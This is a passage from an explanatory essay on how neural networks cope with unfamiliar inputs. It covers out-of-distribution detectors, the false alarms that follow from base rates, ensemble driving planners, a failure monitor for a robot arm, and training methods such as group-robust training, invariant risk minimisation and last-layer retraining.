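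The way Astra played partly supports Kamradt's view. It built compact logical descriptions of each game, with its own shorthand for tracking the state and planning moves, and on 96% of levels it used fewer actions than the median person. A model that had only stored solutions would not need such a method. But reinforcement learning on thousands of similar games could teach the method, and it might not work elsewhere. Astra did far worse on Aggarwal and Welleck's minigames in real time than with the game paused, so at least its skill at playing games had a sharp limit.

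A gain in a field for which the developer hadn't prepared the model would be better evidence of generality. Anthropic claims something close to this for robot control. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1, and it did better than most systems built to control robots. Anthropic says the improvement extends to tasks on which it never explicitly trained the model. The training data could still have included related material, and outsiders can't check how much robot code or simulated movement it contained. In *RoboColosseum*, other general-purpose models rarely finished a task on real robots.

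The public evidence seems to show that training on far more data reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Models now handle new cases within a familiar style or genre much better than the image networks of 2019 did, and near-copies in the training data don't explain the improvement. There is much weaker evidence that they can handle a style or genre missing from their training data. In the one case where researchers removed a whole style from the data, much of the advantage disappeared.

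A developer could run the same experiment on a language model by training two versions, one with interactive puzzle games in its training data and one without, and testing both on ARC-AGI-3. If the version without games scored nearly as well, its ability would have to come from something other than training on such games. If it scored close to zero, training on them would explain most of the gain. Only large developers have the data and computers for this.

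Outsiders can get part of the answer from new kinds of test. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. The most useful results will be the first scores of models finished before the test's format becomes public. High scores from those models would be hard to explain by coverage. Scores near zero, followed by a rapid rise in models trained after the release, would point to coverage, especially if the newer models improved much less on private tests of other kinds. However, the new test is meant to require inventing ideas, so low first scores could also mean that it is harder. ARC Prize would need to show that ordinary people can solve it, as they solved the games of ARC-AGI-3.

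## Can a system detect unfamiliar inputs or be trained to withstand them?

No matter how much data a network is trained on, it will eventually receive inputs unlike any in that data. Engineers can add a detector that flags these inputs, so that the system can do something safer than rely on the network's output. They can also try to train the network to stay accurate on them. Both approaches help in some cases, usually when the engineers had a fair idea beforehand of what would change.

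### Three ways to score an input

Most detectors score each input for familiarity and flag it if the score falls below a threshold. Developers often set the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass.

The simplest score is the network's own confidence. A classifier calculates a number $f_k(x)$ for each class $k$ and converts these numbers into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_k(x)=\frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

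The detector takes the largest probability as its score.

A second method measures distance in feature space. The developer runs the training pictures through the network and records the features that the last layer receives. For each class $c$, the developer calculates the average feature list $\mu_c$, and for all classes together a matrix $\Sigma$ that describes how the features usually vary. If $e(x)$ is the feature list of a new picture, its squared distance from the nearest class is

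$$d(x)=\min_c\,(e(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(e(x)-\mu_c)$$

The matrix gives less weight to differences in directions where familiar pictures vary a lot. A difference of 3 adds 9 to the squared distance in a direction where the usual spread is 1, but only 0.09 where the spread is 10.

The third method uses an ensemble, a set of networks trained for the same job with different random seeds or different samples of the data. The detector runs all of them and measures how much their answers differ. The fifty ResNets of D'Amour and colleagues show why this can work. Pairs of them disagreed twice as often on ObjectNet pictures as on ImageNet pictures of the same classes. But an ensemble of five takes about five times as much computation to run as one network, and if all five have learned the same shortcut, they will give the same wrong answer.

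### What these scores leave out

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) argues that the first two methods don't measure unfamiliarity. Low confidence means that the network can't distinguish between the classes it was trained on, which also happens with familiar inputs. A blurry silhouette that could be a bottle or a can should get a confidence of about 50%, even if the training data contained thousands like it. Conversely, a network that classifies cats and dogs might confidently label an aeroplane "dog" if the aeroplane has whatever feature the network uses to tell the two apart.

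Feature distance has a related weakness, because a network has no reason to learn features that its training task doesn't need. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The dogs landed among the cats in feature space, and the distance score had an AUC of 0.537. (The AUC here measures how well the score ranks familiar pictures above unfamiliar ones, and guessing again gives 0.5.)

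They also tested how well any distance score could work. For several networks trained on ImageNet, they fitted a linear classifier to separate familiar from unfamiliar pictures by their features, using labelled examples of both, which a real detector wouldn't have. Even this classifier made many mistakes on the harder sets. Keeping only the most useful directions in feature space raised the distance score's AUC by more than 10 points on average, but the best directions for one unfamiliar set made detection worse on others.

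Li and colleagues conclude that the whole approach is misconceived and that ensembles and larger models don't fix it. I think their argument shows only that a classifier's features and confidence don't necessarily reveal an unfamiliar input, so no detector built on them is guaranteed to work. The features and confidence may still reveal many unfamiliar inputs in practice.

### Why confidence can rise far from the data

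One might at least expect a network to become unsure when an input is extremely unlike its training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that the opposite can happen. Take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$. Beyond a ReLU network's last bend, each class score follows a straight line:

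$$f_k(\alpha x)=\alpha s_k+a_k$$

Let $m$ be the class with the steepest slope. Its probability is

$$p_m(\alpha x)=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{k\neq m}e^{-\alpha(s_m-s_k)+(a_k-a_m)}}$$

Every exponential in the sum shrinks to zero as $\alpha$ grows, so the confidence approaches 100%. With two classes, equal constants and slopes that differ by 0.2, the confidence is 55% at $\alpha=1$, 88% at $\alpha=10$ and 99.995% at $\alpha=50$. The theorem holds as long as no two classes have identical slopes in every direction, which is a mild condition. Dividing all the scores by a fixed number is a common way to make a network less confident, but its confidence still approaches 100%, just at larger values of $\alpha$.

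A photograph can't grow like this because its pixels have a maximum brightness, and Hein and colleagues say the theorem doesn't directly apply to images. They therefore also measured confidence on real pictures. A network trained on CIFAR-10 had an average confidence of 95% on its own test pictures, 80% on photographs of house numbers and 83% on smoothed random noise. The drop from 95% to 80% fits the drift towards a constant that Kang and colleagues found, but that constant would be 10% for ten equally common classes, so the network's confidence had hardly begun to drift. A confidence threshold that let through 95% of the familiar pictures also let through 78% of the house numbers.

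Hein and colleagues then retrained the network with noise images making up half of each batch, and penalised it for being confident about them. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 didn't change. The retraining lowered its confidence on images that look nothing like its training pictures, but not on similar ones. Average confidence fell to 10% on noise and 33% on house numbers, but stayed at 76% on CIFAR-100, which contains similar small photographs of other things.

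### Close relatives of the training data

In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) used labelling mistakes in ImageNet to build a test of close relatives of the familiar classes. They went through validation pictures that later annotators couldn't assign to any of the 1,000 classes and kept 655 that clearly show something else. One shows a Denison barb, a small fish that the original annotators had labelled "electric ray". Because these pictures were collected in the same way as the familiar ones, a detector can't succeed by noticing a difference in photographic style. Such differences may have made some older tests too easy.

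The team tried 21 detectors on eight classifiers. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar pictures, the best combination still accepted 64.4% of the unfamiliar ones. Even after the team added models that match pictures to text, no combination accepted less than 51%. The test was built to be hard, using unfamiliar pictures that had already fooled people. On NINCO, an earlier and easier test, the lowest share was about a quarter as large.

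Results also depend on the network and the field, so a developer can't assume that a detector with good published results will work on a new network or a new kind of data. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) ran 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50s that differed only in how they had been trained. Many detectors did worse when the training departed from the standard recipe, and a network's ordinary accuracy did not reliably predict how well detection would work. *MOOD* (2026) tested detectors on predictions of the properties of materials and found that every detector without labelled failures to learn from had a median AUC within 0.01 of chance across 264 settings. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (Shah, 2026) had better results on photographs of plant disease. It improved on softmax confidence without losing accuracy by fine-tuning the network for a score that combines the outputs for all classes.

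### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a detector catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones. That is far better than anything in the Fi-ImageNet-1k study. If 1 input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, 100,000 inputs include 100 unfamiliar ones, of which the detector catches 95. It also flags 5% of the other 99,900, which is 4,995. The share of its alarms that are right is

$$\frac{95}{95+4{,}995}\approx1.9\%$$

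Most of the alarms are false because familiar inputs are far more common than unfamiliar ones. On a camera that takes ten pictures a second, this detector would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average. For half its alarms to be correct, it would have to flag only about 0.095% of familiar inputs while still catching 95% of unfamiliar ones.

Waiting for two alarms in a row helps, but less than it would if errors on successive frames were independent. With independent errors, the false-alarm rate would fall to 0.25% and the detector would still catch 90% of unfamiliar cases, so about 27% of its alarms would be right. In practice, successive frames show almost the same scene, so a shadow that triggers a false alarm in one will often trigger another in the next.

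Unfamiliar inputs also don't always cause errors. A car can keep its distance from a strangely painted lorry and then make a mistake at a familiar junction. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) therefore recommends predicting whether the whole machine is about to perform badly.

### A planner that listens to its most pessimistic network

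Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, used an ensemble to choose a car's path as well as to raise alarms. Each network learned from a different resample of the same expert drives. Given a scene $x$ and a planned path $y$, network $k$ outputs $\log q_k(y\mid x)$, a rating of how likely the expert would be to drive that path. The spread of the ratings is the alarm signal:

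$$u(y)=\mathrm{Var}_k\big[\log q_k(y\mid x)\big]$$

To choose a path, the planner gives each candidate the *lowest* rating it gets from any network, and picks the path whose lowest rating is highest. (Another term favours paths that lead to the destination.) With invented ratings, it works like this:

| | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path A | −1 | −9 | −8 | −9 |
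| Path B | −8 | −1 | −9 | −9 |
| Path C | −3 | −4 | −3 | −4 |

A car using only network 1 would take path A, which the other two networks rate as very unlike the expert's driving. A car using the ensemble would take path C.

The team trained the networks in one town of the CARLA simulator and tested them on road layouts missing from it.

| Successful drives (%) | Odd-angled turns | Hills | Roundabouts |
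|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 74 | 70 | 20 |
| Ensemble, highest rating | 69 | 75 | 6 |
| Ensemble, average rating | 84 | 98 | 38 |
| Ensemble, lowest rating | 87 | 88 | 42 |

The planner in the second row, a control, has as many networks as the last two but relies on the most optimistic one, and it did worst at roundabouts. Extra networks therefore don't explain the improvement, and the way the planner combines them matters. The difference on odd-angled turns is within the margin of error. The differences on hills and at roundabouts are about twice the combined standard error, so they are probably real. Even the best planner failed at more than half of the roundabouts.

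To test the alarm, Filos and colleagues took 50 scenes per method that ended in a crash and checked the score four seconds before the crash. Disagreement within the ensemble was a useful warning, but the single network's own rating was not. They didn't report a false-alarm rate, so we can't calculate how many false alarms there would be for each useful one.

### A failure monitor for a robot arm

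An ensemble takes a lot of compute for a model as large as OpenVLA, which has seven billion weights. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) looked for signs of failure inside a single copy instead. Mahato and Ren ran the robot on five simulated LIBERO tasks and covered part of each camera image with a black rectangle, which cut its successes from 57 in 100 to 17. They recorded the activity of one layer at every step, then fitted a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to distinguish steps shortly before a failure from earlier ones.

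On runs with the black rectangle, this monitor had an AUC of 0.972. A rival method, which slightly altered the image several times and measured how much the robot's planned action changed, scored 0.496, no better than guessing. When Mahato and Ren applied the monitor to shifted camera images without refitting it, its AUC fell to 0.689. A change of colour caused no failures in 100 attempts, so the monitor had no failures to predict. A monitor can evidently depend on the shift it trained on, much as the robot's network depends on its own training data.

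The monitor also had the base-rate problem, since only a small share of steps come just before a failure. Its average precision (roughly, the share of its alarms that are right, averaged over possible thresholds) was 0.352, despite the AUC of 0.972. On runs with unaltered images, it gave an average of 3.32 warnings per attempt, enough to interrupt a supervisor several times per task. Some of those warnings may have been justified, since the robot failed 43% of the time with unaltered images.

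Mahato and Ren acknowledge that their monitor may partly have recognised episodes nearly identical to those it was fitted to, because the fitting and testing runs had the same tasks, starting positions and random seed. They also acknowledge that they used unchecked rules to decide when each failure began, fitted the monitor to the last 20 steps before failure but scored it on the last 15, and set the warning threshold using the same runs on which they counted the warnings. They call the result evidence that the information is present inside the network, and don't claim that the monitor could predict failures in new episodes.

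### What to do after an alarm

Stopping is a suitable response for a robot arm over a table, but not always for a car in traffic, as San Francisco's blackout showed. Even for the arm, stopping leaves the problem undiagnosed and the task unfinished. Mahato and Ren stress that this is true of all three responses they tried: stopping the attempt, sending a neutral command and repeating the last movement.

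Slowing down is less disruptive and gives the system more images before it has to act. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so halving the speed cuts it to a quarter. But slowing helps only if the system then does the right thing. The Waymo car that encountered a flood slowed down but still drove into the water.

The third option is to ask a person. At 50 km/h a car covers about 56 metres in four seconds, so a warning four seconds before a crash leaves little time for someone who wasn't already watching. A remote helper needs even longer, so asking a person works better for a car that has already stopped or a robot that can wait.

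How a system should respond to an alarm depends on how often alarms are right. Suppose every unfamiliar input would lead to a failure, and slowing down always prevented it. If 1.9% of alarms are right, slowing down at every alarm is worthwhile when a failure is more than about 54 times as harmful as slowing down. A collision with a pedestrian is easily that harmful, but a robot dropping a sponge is not.

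Engineers can also save the scenes that trigger an alarm, label them and add them to the training data. This should collect rare cases faster than recording more ordinary driving.

### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a rare group has little influence on it. Group-robust training minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_f\;\max_g\;\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\mid \text{group } g\big]$$

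The training procedure keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with high loss, and then adjusts the network to reduce the weighted total loss.

The pedestrian detector discussed earlier has error rates of 1% on common cases and 40% on rare ones. An alternative might have rates of 3% and 10%. If 1% of cases are rare, the first detector has the lower average error (1.4% against 3.1%), so ordinary training would select it. Group-robust training would select the second, which errs 6.5% of the time when half the cases are rare, compared with 20.5% for the first. The error rate on any mixture of the same groups can't exceed the worst group's rate, because an average can't exceed its largest value.

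That ceiling doesn't apply to a group missing from the list. Somebody also has to label the groups, which means knowing the shortcut in advance. And, like importance weighting, the method has little effect once a network has memorised every training example. Sagawa and colleagues, who applied the method to Waterbirds, found that it worked well only if they penalised large weights more strongly or stopped training early.

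### Looking for cues that stay the same

Invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, tries to find the reliable cues without a list of shortcuts. It needs training data from several environments, such as different hospitals. The network has a part $\Phi$ that computes features and a last layer $w$ that turns them into an answer. Training looks for features such that one last layer is the best possible in every environment at once:

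$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\;\sum_e R_e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{where } w \text{ minimises } R_e(\,\cdot\circ\Phi)\text{ for every environment } e$$

In Coloured MNIST, for example, colour might match the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in another. A network that relies on colour should be 80% confident in the first and 90% in the second, so no single last layer is best for both. Shape matches the label 75% of the time in each environment, so the same last layer is best for both, and the method should choose shape.

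If colour had matched 85% of the time in both environments, the method would have had no basis for rejecting it. The environments have to differ in the same respect as the later deployment, and a developer may not have recorded any that do. Memorisation also undermines the method, because a network that fits every example perfectly has a last layer that is already the best in every environment.

### Altering the training examples

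Data augmentation is a simpler method, in which the developer adds copies of the training pictures with different crops, colours or brightness but the same labels. Like domain randomisation in a simulator, this can make a misleading cue useless to the network.

The developer has to know that an alteration leaves the right answer unchanged. A mirrored photograph of a cat still shows a cat, but mirroring a road sign can turn "keep left" into "keep right". Training on one alteration may also do little to help the system handle another, as earlier experiments with different kinds of blur showed.

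### Ordinary training as a rival

By 2020 researchers had published many methods for training networks to work in new domains, usually reporting better results than ordinary training. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) checked these claims with a common set of tests called DomainBed. It covers seven image collections, each divided into domains such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. A network trains on all but one of the domains and is then tested on the one left out. Every method used the same kind of network and had the same opportunity to tune its settings. Under those conditions, carefully tuned ordinary training did about as well on average as the special methods, or better.

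Part of the difficulty is choosing the settings. By assumption, the developer has no pictures from the new domain to show which settings work there, and choosing them by looking at the test domain leaks test information into training. That leaves held-out pictures from the old domains, which, as with the two eye-disease networks, may not show which version will do better elsewhere.

The average over seven datasets means that a new method needs to be compared with a well-tuned ordinary one before anyone accepts that it is better. It doesn't prove that the special methods are useless. Group-robust training uses group labels, so a test without them can't measure how much it helps when they are available.

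Less specialised methods have helped more broadly. In a review the following year, Sinha and colleagues reported that performance on new domains often improves most with larger models, larger and more varied training data, and augmentation or other ways of building in the developer's knowledge. This agrees with the experiments on CLIP, in which the variety of the pictures mattered more than the training objective.

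### Retraining only the last layer

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko and colleagues, 2023) presents a remedy for shortcuts that takes less computation. A network that relies on the background in Waterbirds has often learned to recognise the birds as well, but its last layer gives the background too much weight. The researchers froze the rest of the network and trained a new last layer on a small set of pictures in which the background no longer predicted the bird. This matched more elaborate methods on such tests.

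Suppose, as a simplification, that the last layer computes a score by multiplying a background feature by 3 and adding a bird feature. The background feature is +1 for water and −1 for land, and the bird feature is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird. A waterbird in a forest scores $-3+1=-2$, so the network calls it a landbird. If the last layer is refitted on data where each kind of bird appears equally often on land and water, the background doesn't help predict the bird, so its weight moves towards zero and the same picture gets a positive score. In a ResNet-50 with two classes, this refitting adjusts about 4,000 of more than 20 million parameters.

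The method can only use features that the frozen layers still compute. The ResNet-18 trained on cats, trucks and aeroplanes grouped dogs with cats, and no last layer can separate two kinds of picture that have the same features. The developer also has to know about the shortcut in order to assemble pictures that lack it.

### Adapting while in use

A network can also keep adapting after deployment. Unlabelled inputs from its new setting are often easy to collect, and Sinha and colleagues note that even simple methods can improve a lot by using them.

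One method updates the network's normalisation layers, which subtract each internal signal's average and divide by its spread. Suppose a signal averaged 100 with a spread of 20 in daytime training, but averages 40 with a spread of 10 at night. A night-time value of 50 is slightly high, but the old figures convert it to $(50-100)/20=-2.5$, which is very low. The new figures convert it to $(50-40)/10=+1$.

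Subtracting a signal's recent average causes errors if the recent inputs are an unusual mixture. Suppose a sorting robot uses a signal that averages −1 for bottles and +1 for cans, and answers "can" when the signal is above zero. If only cans arrive for an hour, the recent average becomes +1. Subtracting it shifts the signals for cans to around zero, so the robot calls about half of them bottles.

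Another method adjusts the weights to make the network's answers more confident, on the theory that a well-adapted network usually gives confident answers. Because the method has no labels, it can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If the network assigns a 60% probability to a wrong answer, the update raises that probability, and repeated updates can push the network towards giving the same answer for every input.

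Labels from a person avoid that problem. Filos and colleagues built a version of their planner that asked an expert to take over when its networks disagreed, then learned from the expert's driving. Its success rate on the hardest layouts rose with the number of demonstrations, though the expert was the simulator's autopilot, which can take over repeatedly without tiring. The team warns that this kind of learning needs many examples and can make a network worse at what it had already learned. A car that learns to handle roundabouts this way would need testing again on ordinary junctions, because the new training changes its network's weights.
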